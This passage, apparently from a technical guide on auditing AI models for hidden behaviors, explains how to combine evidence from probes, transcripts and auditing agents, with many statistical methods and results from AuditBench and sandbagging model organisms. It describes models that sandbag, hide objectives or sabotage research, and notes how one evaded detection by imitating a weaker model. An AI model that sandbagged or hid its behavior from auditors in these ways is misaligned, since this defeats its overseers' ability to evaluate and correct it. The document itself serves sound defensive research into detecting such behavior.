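Wald and colleagues applied a single cutoff to the final risk rather than a fixed cutoff to each marker, because the right cutoff for one marker depends on the results of the others. With all three markers, a cutoff of 1 in 250 would detect 61% of affected pregnancies with 5.0% false positives, and a cutoff of 1 in 100 would detect 44% with 1.7%. They also argued against automatically testing older women and using the blood markers only for younger ones, because age is one more piece of evidence. England now offers further testing at a risk of 1 in 150 or higher, according to the overview of the *NHS Fetal Anomaly Screening Programme (FASP)*.

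Their estimates show how much each marker added.

| Markers used with the mother's age | False positives at 60% detection |
|---|---|
| Alpha-fetoprotein | 20% |
| Estriol | 14% |
| hCG | 9.5% |
| Alpha-fetoprotein and hCG | 6.7% |
| All three | 4.7% |

Later tests added another blood marker, inhibin A. They also added two first-trimester measurements, one of the blood protein PAPP-A and one, by ultrasound, of fluid at the back of the fetus's neck. Wald, Walters and colleagues (2003), in *First and second trimester antenatal screening for Down's syndrome*, compared these tests using data from 47,053 pregnancies, 101 of them affected. Cuckle (2014), in *Prenatal Screening Using Maternal Markers*, used a statistical model to predict the tests' performance.

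| Test (all include age) | False positives at 85% detection, 2003 study | Detection at 5% false positives, 2014 model |
|---|---|---|
| Double: alpha-fetoprotein and a form of hCG | 13.1% | 61% |
| Triple: adds estriol | 9.3% | 65% |
| Quadruple: adds inhibin A | 6.2% | 71% |
| Combined: ultrasound, PAPP-A and a form of hCG, all in the first trimester | 6.1% | 87% |
| Integrated: first-trimester ultrasound and PAPP-A, then the quadruple markers | 1.2% | 93% |

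Adding markers helps in both columns, but the columns differ on how good each test is. The 2003 study found the quadruple and combined tests about equal, while in Cuckle's model the combined test is much better. At 85% detection, the quadruple test's false positive rate is 15% in Cuckle's model and 6.2% in the study. Estimates of error rates can differ this much even in a field with tens of thousands of cases.

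The individual markers are no better than a mediocre audit tool. Cuckle gives separations, calculated much like d′, of 0.79 for alpha-fetoprotein, 0.83 for estriol and 1.15 for hCG. The markers combine well because they are nearly independent. In the 1988 study, correlations between markers in unaffected pregnancies ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. *Expanded conventional first trimester screening* found that correlations between its markers were mostly below 0.4. Auditors should therefore look for tools that work in different ways, such as a probe and a training test, before adding another prompt.

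Schneider and Mizejewski (2007), in *Multi-marker testing for cancer*, urged cancer researchers to copy prenatal screening instead of searching for one perfect marker. The triple and quadruple prenatal tests calculate a risk from the exact level of each marker, though the paper wrongly describes them as counting the markers that suggest the condition. It correctly identifies an important obstacle, which is that a chromosome test shows definitively whether a pregnancy is affected, whereas cancer may take years to appear. Auditors are in a worse position, because no equivalent test exists for a hidden behavior. Shenoy and colleagues also had only two sandbagging models to work with, compared with the 77 affected pregnancies to which Wald and colleagues could fit their curves.

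### Combining p-values

With so few sandbaggers, an auditor can't estimate the joint distribution that the likelihood ratio requires, but can compute p-values from the controls alone. Researchers who build detectors for unfamiliar inputs to machine-learning systems have the same problem, so *Combine and Conquer* (2024) combines the p-values from several detectors.

Suppose that three tools rank a target against the controls and give p-values of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.20. Their product is 0.0008, but that is not itself a p-value, because multiplying three numbers below 1 usually gives a small result. Ronald Fisher's method, which the *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007) traces to the 1932 edition of his textbook, corrects for this. The auditor calculates

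X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

and compares X with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Here X is 14.3, and the combined p-value is 0.027.

Stouffer's method converts each p-value to a z-score, its position on the normal curve, then adds the z-scores and divides by √k, where k is the number of p-values. The z-scores here are 1.75, 1.28 and 0.84, so the result is 3.87 / √3 = 2.24, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.013. According to the same bibliography, the method comes from a footnote in a 1949 study of soldiers.

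Both calculations assume that the tools are independent. Stouffer's method is easy to correct for correlation, because the sum of k z-scores with pairwise correlation ρ has variance k + k(k − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, the auditor divides 3.87 by √6 instead of √3, and the p-value rises from 0.013 to 0.057, so the result is no longer significant at the 5% level.

Brown's method does the same for Fisher's. As *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* explains, correlation leaves the average of X at 2k but increases its variance, so Brown compares X with a chi-squared distribution rescaled to have the right average and variance. In the example, this gives about 0.065.

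The Cauchy combination test needs no estimate of the correlation. Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, transform each p-value into tan((0.5 − p)π), average the results and convert the average back:

combined p = 0.5 − arctan(average) / π.

The transformed values follow a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that one extreme value dominates the average. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) notes that the combined p-value is exact if the tools are independent and also if they always agree. If an auditor ran the same tool three times and got 0.05 each time, the Cauchy test would correctly return 0.05, while Fisher's method would return 0.006. Between these extremes the combined p-value is an approximation, which Liu and Xie find most accurate for very small p-values. Audits with a few dozen controls can't produce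 p-values that small.

The best method depends on how the evidence is likely to be spread across the tools. The last column below describes a target that outscores all 56 controls on one tool (p = 1/57) and is exactly average on the other two.

| Method | 0.04, 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.018, 0.50 and 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Stouffer, assuming independence | 0.013 | 0.11 |
| Fisher, assuming independence | 0.027 | 0.09 |
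| Stouffer with a correlation of 0.5 | 0.057 | 0.20 |
| Brown with a correlation of 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.14 |
| Cauchy | 0.076 | 0.05 |

Stouffer's method suits a behavior that should slightly affect every tool's results, while the Cauchy combination test suits one that only a single tool is likely to catch. An auditor has to choose the method before seeing the results, because picking whichever one gives the smallest p-value would overstate the evidence.

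With a reasonable number of controls, the auditor can handle the correlation more safely by adding up each model's z-scores across the tools and ranking the target's total among the controls' totals. The controls' totals already include the effect of whatever makes the tools err together on clean models, so the auditor doesn't have to estimate ρ or trust an approximation. The usual limits of ranking against controls still apply.

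Higher criticism is for a different situation, in which an auditor has hundreds of measurements and expects only a few to react, each of them weakly. One example is a set of 200 probes, each for a different concept. If nothing is wrong, about 10 of the 200 should have p-values below 0.05. If 20 do, the excess is 10 / √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 3.2 standard deviations. Higher criticism repeats this comparison at many cutoffs and takes the largest excess:

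HC = the maximum over i of √n × (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎ × (1 − p₍ᵢ₎)),

where p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest of n p-values. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004), which credits the idea to John Tukey, proves that in large samples it detects such signals whenever the ideal likelihood-ratio test could, without knowing how many measurements react or how strongly. The proof concerns independent measurements, and probes on one model's activations are far from independent. An auditor should therefore calculate HC for every control too, and rank the target among them. With three or four tools the method is no use.

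### Averaging e-values

An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 across clean models, so clean models rarely have large ones. For example, at most 1 clean model in 20 can have an e-value of 20 or more, since otherwise the average would exceed 1. A likelihood ratio is an e-value if the clean models' curve is correct, because its average over clean models is then the area under the sandbaggers' curve, which is 1.

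An auditor can average e-values from several tools without knowing how the tools are correlated, which *E-values* (2019) lists as a key advantage over Fisher's method. If three tools each give e-values that average at most 1 among clean models, the mean of the three also averages at most 1, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the parts are dependent. Multiplying e-values is valid for independent tools but not, in general, for dependent ones. If three copies of one tool each gave an e-value of 5, multiplying would overstate the evidence as 125, while averaging would give 5.

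Averaging gives no extra weight to agreement between tools. The average cannot exceed the largest e-value, so even three independent tools that each give 5 produce only 5. In the earlier example, the likelihood ratios of 6.8, 3 and 5 multiply to 102 but average 4.9. *Optimal testing using combined test statistics across independent studies* (2023) notes that when every e-value is at least 1, no valid method of combining independent e-values gives more than their product.

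The loss is worse when the tools give p-values, which must first be converted to e-values. According to *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022), any nonnegative decreasing function can do this if the area under it between 0 and 1 is at most 1. One such function, 1 / (2√p), turns p-values of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.20 into e-values of 2.5, 1.6 and 1.1. Their average is 1.7, which is almost no evidence. A single p-value would have to be about 0.0006 to give an e-value of 20. Averaging is a good choice when at least one tool can give very strong evidence and nobody knows how the tools are related. For a handful of weak signals, ranking a combined score among the controls is much more sensitive.

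### Flagging a model if any tool fires, or only if all do

Many audit teams don't combine scores at all. Each tool has its own threshold, and the team flags a model if any tool fires or only if they all do. If k independent tools each have a sensitivity of s and a false alarm rate of f, the rates are as follows:

- If any tool is enough, sensitivity is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ and the false alarm rate is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.
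- If all tools must fire, sensitivity is sᵏ and the false alarm rate is fᵏ.

The table compares these rules for three tools that each catch 60% of sandbaggers and flag 10% of clean models. The last two columns assume normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.5.

| Rule | Sensitivity, independent | False alarms, independent | Sensitivity, correlated | False alarms, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
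| Any of the three | 94% | 27% | 83% | 22% |
| At least two | 65% | 2.8% | 62% | 6.6% |
| All three | 22% | 0.1% | 35% | 1.6% |

Correlation weakens unanimous results the most. When all three tools flag a model, the likelihood ratio is 216 if the tools are independent but about 22 if they are correlated, because the correlation makes them 16 times as likely to all be wrong at once.

The "any" rule makes sense when each tool finds different behaviors. In AuditBench, an investigator with ordinary chat tools identified the model that defers too much to users in 17 of 64 runs and the model with an animal welfare agenda in 60. When the investigator could also read summaries of conversations produced by Petri, an automated auditing agent, the first count rose to 41 and the second fell to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the two approaches complement each other. But under the "any" rule,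 each tool needs a stricter threshold. With three independent tools, each tool's false alarm rate has to stay below 1.7% to keep the overall rate at 5%.

The "all" rule suits cases where flagging a model would have very serious consequences, but a negative result from any one tool is enough to prevent a flag. The rule would have cleared Cedar, which the probes and the training test flagged, because its transcripts looked normal.

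Reducing each score to yes or no also loses information, because a score just above the threshold counts as much as one far above it. Averaging the three independent scores and setting the threshold for a 2.8% false alarm rate would catch 77% of sandbaggers, compared with 65% for the two-out-of-three rule. If the tools are correlated, the advantage shrinks to about 3 percentage points, so a team that wants a simple rule loses little by using two-out-of-three.

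### Equal weights or learned weights

The averages above give every tool equal weight, although some tools are better than others. With enough labeled models, an auditor could fit a regression to estimate the right weights. But even AuditBench, which is large for this field, covers only 14 behaviors, and sandbagging is not one of them.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that equal weights are often good enough. If the measures are on the same scale and people know which direction is bad for each, adding them predicts new cases nearly as well as a fitted regression. Adding them often predicts better when the regression was fitted to few cases, because fitted weights pick up chance patterns in a small sample. Equal weights avoid this because they aren't estimated from the sample.

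Suppose three independent tools have separations of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. Ideal weights, which are proportional to these values, give a combined separation of 1.50. Equal weights give 1.39, a loss of 7%. An auditor who estimated the separations from ten organisms and ten controls would have a standard error of about 0.45 on each, larger than the weakest tool's true separation. By a rough calculation, weights based on those estimates would give 1.37 on average, no better than equal weights. Weights estimated from two organisms and 56 controls, as in the sandbagging case, would give only about 1.2.

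Research on judge panels also offers little support for elaborate weights. Kohli compared the nine judges' majority vote with what independent judges of the same accuracy would achieve. Established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the two, even when given the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues built a selector that used 100 labeled examples to choose between majority voting and more specialized rules. It chose plain majority voting on all eight new datasets.

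With equal weights, adding a fourth, worthless tool to the three above would lower the combined separation from 1.39 to 1.20, so the auditor should first check that a tool has some ability to separate organisms from controls. If one tool is far better than the rest, the auditor should use it alone. Averaging a tool that has a separation of 2.0 with two at 0.3 gives a combined separation of 1.5, and on one of Kohli's datasets the best judge was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the whole panel. Near-duplicate tools should share a single weight. With three prompting tools and one probe, it is better to average the prompting scores first and then average the result with the probe's score. Otherwise the prompting tools will have three times the probe's weight while providing much the same evidence as each other.

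### When tools conflict or find nothing

The blue team had conflicting evidence about Cedar in the first phase. The probes pointed to sandbagging, but nobody found a suspicious transcript, and prompting improved Cedar's results less than it improved those of Yew, a benign model. The team put the probability that Cedar sandbagged at 25%.

Counting the tools on each side would have led to the same mistake. The auditor should compare how likely each result would be if the model were sandbagging with how likely it would be if the model weren't. Cedar imitated a weaker model, so its transcripts would have looked innocent whether or not it was sandbagging. For this kind of sandbagger, a clean transcript has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and does little to offset the evidence from the probes. The blue team didn't know how Cedar had been trained, but it could have considered that Cedar might be imitating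 a weaker model and given the transcripts less weight.

A conflict may also have an innocent explanation that the auditor can check. If a probe gives Baobab high scores and the highest fall on double negatives, the auditor can compare Baobab with a benign model that also overuses them. If that model scores just as high, the probe's result is no longer evidence of sandbagging.

Methods for combining p-values handle disagreement between tools differently, often without the auditor noticing. If two tools give p-values of 0.01 and 0.99, Stouffer's method and the Cauchy test both return 0.5, as if there were no evidence. Fisher's method returns 0.056 because it is more sensitive to the smallest p-value, as *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) explains. Fisher's method is more sensible if the second tool may be unable to detect the behavior, but Stouffer's is better if both tools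 should react to it.

How much a silent tool counts as evidence of absence depends on how often it would have fired if the behavior were present. Its likelihood ratio is

(1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false alarm rate).

If a tool with 60% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.44, which cuts the odds of a hidden behavior by more than half. If its sensitivity is only 15%, the ratio is 0.94, and finding nothing barely changes the odds. Prenatal screening uses the same calculation for signs on an ultrasound scan. Cuckle gives a likelihood ratio of 49 if the fetus's nasal bone is absent and 0.31 if it is present, so the normal result is also evidence, though much weaker. He rejects letting a clear scan overrule an earlier high-risk result and recommends revising the risk with the ratio for each sign, whether or not it is seen.

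A tool's failure to find a behavior can be stronger evidence of absence for some behaviors than for others. Suppose AuditBench's investigator with ordinary chat tools would wrongly name any given behavior in 5% of runs on clean models. Failing to find an animal welfare agenda would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.07, but failing to find excessive deference would have a ratio of 0.77. Repeated runs on the same model are correlated, so they add less evidence than multiplying these ratios would suggest.

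Sensitivity measured on other models may not apply to the target, so it helps to test the tool on the target. The blue team did this with its probes by prompting each model to sandbag and checking whether the probe's score rose. On Oak it didn't, and the team rightly disregarded that probe. Taylor and colleagues later confirmed that the probe scored Oak no higher when Oak was sandbagging than when Oak had its password. A low score from a probe that fails this check has a likelihood ratio of 1, as does a test that nobody ran, such as training Oak on a capture-the-flag demonstration. An audit report should not list either as a negative result.

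## When an agent or a person weighs the evidence

In most audits, an AI agent or a person looks through the tools' output, decides what it shows and writes a report. Few auditors multiply likelihood ratios or combine p-values. Unlike a formula, a reader can notice something that nobody thought to score. But readers also overlook good evidence and follow false leads, and several experiments have measured how much these mistakes reduce auditing agents' performance.

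### Giving an agent more tools

Sheshadri and colleagues tested AuditBench's automated investigator in 13 tool configurations. One was ordinary chat, and each of the others added a single tool. The investigator audited each of the 56 models 16 times in every configuration, so each configuration's success rate comes from 896 runs.

| What the investigator could use | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
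| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

A scaffolded tool uses a second model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts, run the target on all of them and return the results together. Honesty steering pushes the target's activations in a direction that the researchers computed by contrasting honest and dishonest answers. The investigator sees each answer with and without steering.

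The plain and scaffolded versions of a tool give the same kind of access to the target. The plain version lets the investigator decide what to try, and it did no better than chat alone. Using a fixed procedure to make that decision, as the scaffolded version does, raised the success rate by about 17 to 23 percentage points.

Most of the gain came from models trained on invented documents. The hardest models to audit had learned their behavior from conversations and then received the harsher training against confessing. Nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone on those models, and the best tool beat chat alone by only 2.1 points. Nobody knows which kind of model would more closely resemble one whose hidden behavior arose naturally.

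The drop with Petri's summaries is about two standard errors, assuming all the runs are independent. But the runs are 16 repeats on each of 56 models, so they aren't fully independent, and the drop could be chance. The 13-point drop with honesty steering is about six standard errors under the same assumption, so it is much harder to dismiss as chance.

Even 58.0% is generous, because a run counts as a success if any of its ten guesses is right. A company that received the ten guesses would not know which to act on.

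### Why good evidence did not lead to correct answers

An extra tool can't make an ideal auditor worse, because an ideal auditor could ignore it. But the investigator performed worse with some tools, and with others it failed to benefit from evidence that was clearly present. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

Agents often leave useful tools unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never called it. Scaffolded text completion reliably exposed some of the behaviors that models had learned from documents, but investigators with the plain version found those behaviors in only about 15% of runs. Agents also used tools badly. They often prefilled the target's response with words it would probably have said anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues add in their blog post that even when a tool was producing useful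 evidence, agents often called it only 5 to 10 times before returning to ordinary conversation.

Noisy tools also distract agents from approaches that would have worked. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which the chat-only investigators almost never raised. Models under honesty steering often falsely confessed to misbehavior, and the investigators pursued those confessions.

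Finally, an agent can see the evidence and never form the right hypothesis. One model passes off rigged code as a solution to impossible problems. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but investigators then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators misread it as flattery.

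Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools' outputs without an investigator agent, to separate the quality of each tool from the agent's skill in using it. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each output along with a description of the true behavior. The judge marked an output as strong evidence if the output essentially revealed the behavior, or pointed closely enough to the right area that follow-up questions would probably uncover it. They then counted the target models for which at least 10% of a tool's outputs were strong evidence, or at least five outputs for a tool with 50 per model.

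A tool can do well on this measure and still not help the investigator, because recognizing evidence for a known behavior is much easier than guessing an unknown one. The measure also has no controls. This matters because the introspection adapter averaged 15.8% on the control models, so the average control would pass a 10% cutoff too. A fairer version would include outputs from models with other behaviors and count how often the judge called those strong evidence too.

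The investigator in these tests was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The researchers expect the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. More capable agents should use their tools more thoroughly, but they would still need a way to tell a false confession from a real one.

### More tools in the fine-tuning audits

The agent that audited customers' fine-tuned models did not improve steadily with more tools either. Each row of the table adds one tool to those in the rows above. The figures come from Egler and colleagues.

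| Tools available | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reading examples from the training data | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| Adding questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 0.788 | 20.3% |
| Adding a safety benchmark that the agent can tailor to a suspected attack | 0.865 | 47.7% |
| Adding a summary of the whole training set | 0.811 | 4.2% |
| Adding Python code | 0.811 | 56.2% |

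The three-tool set has the highest AUROC, and the full set of five does worse than reading the training data alone. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the full set detects the most and the four-tool set is almost useless, but these detection rates are erratic because they depend on a single benign audit. The difference between AUROCs of 0.865 and 0.811 is only about 1.6 standard errors even if every audit was independent, and there were only 13 models. The results therefore do not prove that the extra tools did harm, but they give no reason to assume that more tools improve an audit.

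Egler and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why scores rose for both harmful and benign fine-tunes. With more ways to question a model, the agent found more of the harmful fine-tunes, but it also found real weaknesses in benign ones, because ordinary fine-tuning can slightly damage a model's safeguards. They add that a strong enough auditor can get a benign model to misbehave. The summary tool did help with one attack, in which 1% of the training data was harmful and the agent was unlikely to come across the harmful examples by reading through the data.

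### Pooling many investigations

An auditor can also run the same agent many times and combine the results. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues designed an auditing game for human teams. The target model has odd habits, such as preferring recipes with chocolate, and players have to find the hidden objective behind them. Three of the four human teams succeeded. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that a single investigator agent playing this game succeeded 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When another agent aggregated the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

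The pooling agent worked from written findings instead of averaging scores. It started with ten randomly chosen reports, according to reading notes by Boyer (2025), also titled *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. If each investigation had a 13% chance of finding the objective, at least one of ten would find it 75% of the time. The pooling agent found the objective only 42% of the time, so it probably often had the right answer among its reports and did not choose it. Still, a vote for the most common answer could easily miss an objective named in only one or two of the ten reports.

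Nobody counted false alarms, because the game has no clean models. Egler and colleagues point out that the players know something is wrong with the target and only have to find out what. Pooling could increase false alarms as well as successes. If each investigation of a clean model had a 5% chance of producing a convincing report of a hidden objective that doesn't exist, ten independent investigations would produce at least one such report about 40% of the time. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, and acknowledges that the agent's results on it may be unrepresentative.

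Egler and colleagues did include benign models when they tested pooling. A second agent received the final assessments from ten audits and could read the full transcripts and investigate further before giving its own risk score. With access only to the training data and the models, it detected 49.4% of harmful fine-tuning with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for single audits with the same tools. The AUROC rose from 0.788 to 0.843. This is better evidence for pooling than Anthropic's result, although five benign models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate.

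But a pooled verdict, in which a second agent weighs ten audits, takes more than ten times as much work as a single audit. One audit with the tailored benchmark as a third tool detected 45.3% with no false alarms and had a higher AUROC, 0.865. Before running ten audits, an auditor should therefore check whether one better-equipped audit would do as well. Averaging the ten risk scores also takes less work than a pooled verdict, because it needs no second agent.

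### The dispute over clinical and statistical prediction

Human auditors are not reliably better than agents at weighing mixed evidence. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) collected 104 human audits of research projects in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. The auditors' suspicion ratings had an AUROC of 0.59 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.77), which is not distinguishable from chance.

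Psychologists have argued for decades about whether an expert or a formula is better at combining facts about a person. Grove and Meehl (1996) trace the dispute in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men released on parole in Illinois. For each man, Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offenses, were favorable. Three prison psychiatrists predicted success on parole slightly better than this count did, but they predicted failure much worse and left many cases undecided.

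Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reviewed about 20 such comparisons. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them, after a later correction to one study. By 1996, Grove had found 136 studies, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the experts were clearly better in 8. A clear difference meant roughly the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

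In most of these studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more. Their experience made little difference. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where experts do better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common.

The average advantage is modest, and half of the studies were ties. The formulas also had a list of facts worth measuring and many past cases with known outcomes, both of which auditors usually lack. Grove and Meehl partly answer this objection by arguing that experts without a formula can build one from their pooled opinions, then check it by counting its hits and misses over a few hundred cases. Unlike a clinic, which eventually learns which patients recovered, an audit team may never learn whether a model it cleared had a hidden behavior, so it would have to count hits and misses on model organisms and controls.

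Many professionals say they use both formulas and their own judgment. Grove and Meehl object that this doesn't help when the two disagree. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school still has to admit or reject the applicant. A company has the same problem when its scoring rule flags a model that its reviewers would clear.

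### When judgment should prevail

Meehl himself gave an example of a good reason to overrule a formula. An equation predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the movies tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who learns this should disregard the equation, because the broken leg is decisive and nobody would have thought to include it as a variable.

An audit can turn up evidence that a rule fixed in advance would miss. AuditBench's investigator rarely discovered through chat alone that a model favored Anthropic researchers. With scaffolded user persona sampling, the audited model wrote messages from imaginary users, who kept saying they worked at Anthropic. No existing score measured how often such users mention Anthropic. The investigator then compared how it treated users from different AI labs, and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained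 on documents and 14 of 16 on the model trained on conversations. Both models had received the milder training against confessing. In the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, the average scores revealed only one of three saboteurs, but a reader then caught all three.

In a 1989 article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions and make its predictions worse. The automated transcript reader made this kind of mistake when it flagged Baobab partly for scoring close to half.

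A fixed rule gives the same verdict on the same evidence, no matter how alarming one transcript sounds or which hypothesis the auditor formed first. Its main advantage is that an auditor can apply it unchanged to control models and measure its false alarm rate. A person's false alarm rate is hard to measure this way, because they can't play the same auditing game twice without remembering the answer. An agent also relies on judgment, but an auditor can measure its error rates like those of any other tool because, as Anthropic points out, researchers can start many copies of it from the same state.

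When the evidence consists of several weak scores, as with Cedar and Oak, a rule should therefore decide, because a person can't reliably judge how much a ratio of 2.1 from one tool adds to a raised probe score from another. If someone finds a transcript in which the model plainly does what the auditors feared, that person's judgment should override the rule, provided another person can see the behavior in the same transcript.

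### Dividing the work

Grove and Meehl distinguish between gathering facts and combining them, which suggests a practical compromise in which a formula combines human judgments. In 1941, Wittman predicted how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy by adding up 30 ratings with fixed weights. Many of the ratings were psychiatrists' highly subjective opinions. The formula was right for about 81% of 343 patients, while the psychiatric staff's own overall predictions were right for about 45%, even though the same staff probably influenced the assessment of outcomes.

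An audit team could work the same way. A reviewer might read the 20 most suspicious transcripts from the target and from each of 19 controls, shuffled together and without the models' names. For each transcript, the reviewer marks only whether it shows the suspected behavior. The team then ranks the target by its number of marks. If it comes first with no ties, the p-value is 1/20, or 5%. This takes 400 readings, about ten afternoons at 40 transcripts each. The result still depends on the reviewer's ability to recognize sabotage, but the reviewer can't let a model's worst transcript influence how they judge its others, because they don't know which transcripts came from the same model.

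People can also choose what to measure and let a model combine the measurements, a division of labor that *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* attributes to several scholars. This suits auditing agents, which are better at testing for a named behavior than at guessing an unnamed one. Besides its investigator, Anthropic built an agent that takes a description of a behavior and writes a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behavior from models without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors. A human or AI investigator can therefore propose a behavior, and the auditor can then measure it in the target and the controls.

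Keeping sources of evidence separate until the end helps in open-ended searches. An audit team could run one investigator with Petri's summaries and another without them, then combine their guesses. If the two runs succeeded independently, at least one would name the right behavior about 74% of the time for AuditBench's deferential models and 97% for those with the animal welfare agenda. The better of the two configurations achieved 64% and 94% on its own. However, someone would then have to check twenty guesses instead of ten, most of them wrong.

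A team that lets reviewers overrule its scoring rule should require them to cite the transcript that justifies each override, and should count how often they override the rule on control models. Letting reviewers add flags but not remove them works like flagging a model whenever any one tool flags it. The team should report the false alarm rate of the rule and the reviewers combined.

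## Controlling false alarms across many models and behaviors

A false alarm rate describes a single test, but an audit team that checks 50 models for 14 behaviors runs 700 tests. If every model is clean and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the team will raise 35 false flags on average. If the tests are also independent, each model has a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of getting at least one flag.

The team can reduce false flags by demanding stronger evidence from each test, but it will then miss more hidden behaviors. Under the normal curves assumed earlier for the introspection adapter, a test with a 5% false alarm rate catches 62% of sandbaggers. Dividing the 5% among 14 tests lowers each test's detection rate to 23%, and dividing it among all 700 lowers it to 3%.

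### Which error rate to control

The family-wise error rate is the probability of raising at least one false flag in a group of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all the flags. If V is the number of false flags and R the number of flags in total,

family-wise error rate = P(V ≥ 1), and false discovery rate = average of V / max(R, 1).

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argue that the family-wise error rate matters when a single wrong result would probably make the overall conclusion wrong. If any flag delays a release, one false alarm in 14 tests is enough to hold back a clean model, so the developer should control the family-wise rate across the 14 tests on that model. The calculation should exclude tests on 49 other models, since they can't delay this release.

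A survey that picks out models for further investigation can tolerate some false leads, because one among ten wastes some time but doesn't invalidate the other nine. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false, for this kind of screening, and give the example of searching many chemicals for new drugs. If every model in the survey is clean, this rate equals the chance of raising at least one false flag, because any flag makes the false share 100%. Otherwise it is usually lower, so controlling it allows a more lenient threshold.

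### Three procedures and an example

Bonferroni's procedure flags a test if its p-value is at most α/m, where m is the number of tests and α is the acceptable family-wise error rate. It works no matter how the tests depend on one another, because the chance that at least one of m events happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) improved on Bonferroni's correction. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2) and so on, flagging each result until a p-value exceeds its threshold. In *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, Aickin and Gensler (1996) call Holm's procedure uniformly better, because it flags everything that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more. Both procedures give the same guarantee.

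The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate at a chosen level q. The auditor finds the largest rank i for which

i-th smallest p-value ≤ (i / m) × q,

and flags the i tests with the smallest p-values. The reasoning is that flagging every p-value up to some cutoff s produces at most m × s false flags on average. Dividing m × s by the number of flags gives an estimate of the false share, and the procedure picks the most lenient cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below q.

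Suppose an auditor tests 20 models for sandbagging. The six smallest p-values are in the table, and the other 14 are all above 0.1.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit at 5% | Holm limit at 5% | Benjamini–Hochberg limit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.020 |
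| 5 | 0.03 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.030 |

Bonferroni and Holm each flag one model. Benjamini–Hochberg flags four at the 10% level and would flag three at 5%, so part of the difference comes from the more lenient level. The 10% is an average over the whole list and over many such surveys. It doesn't mean that the fourth model has a 90% chance of being a sandbagger, and the weakest flags on a list are usually the least reliable.

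Strong results also make it easier to flag weak ones. If the team had mixed ten model organisms into this batch to test its reviewers, and all ten had tiny p-values, the p-value limit for the next model would rise from 0.5% to 11/30 × 10%, or 3.7%. The team could then flag a clean model with a p-value of 3% because of the organisms, so it should leave the organisms out of the calculation.

### Too few controls for small p-values

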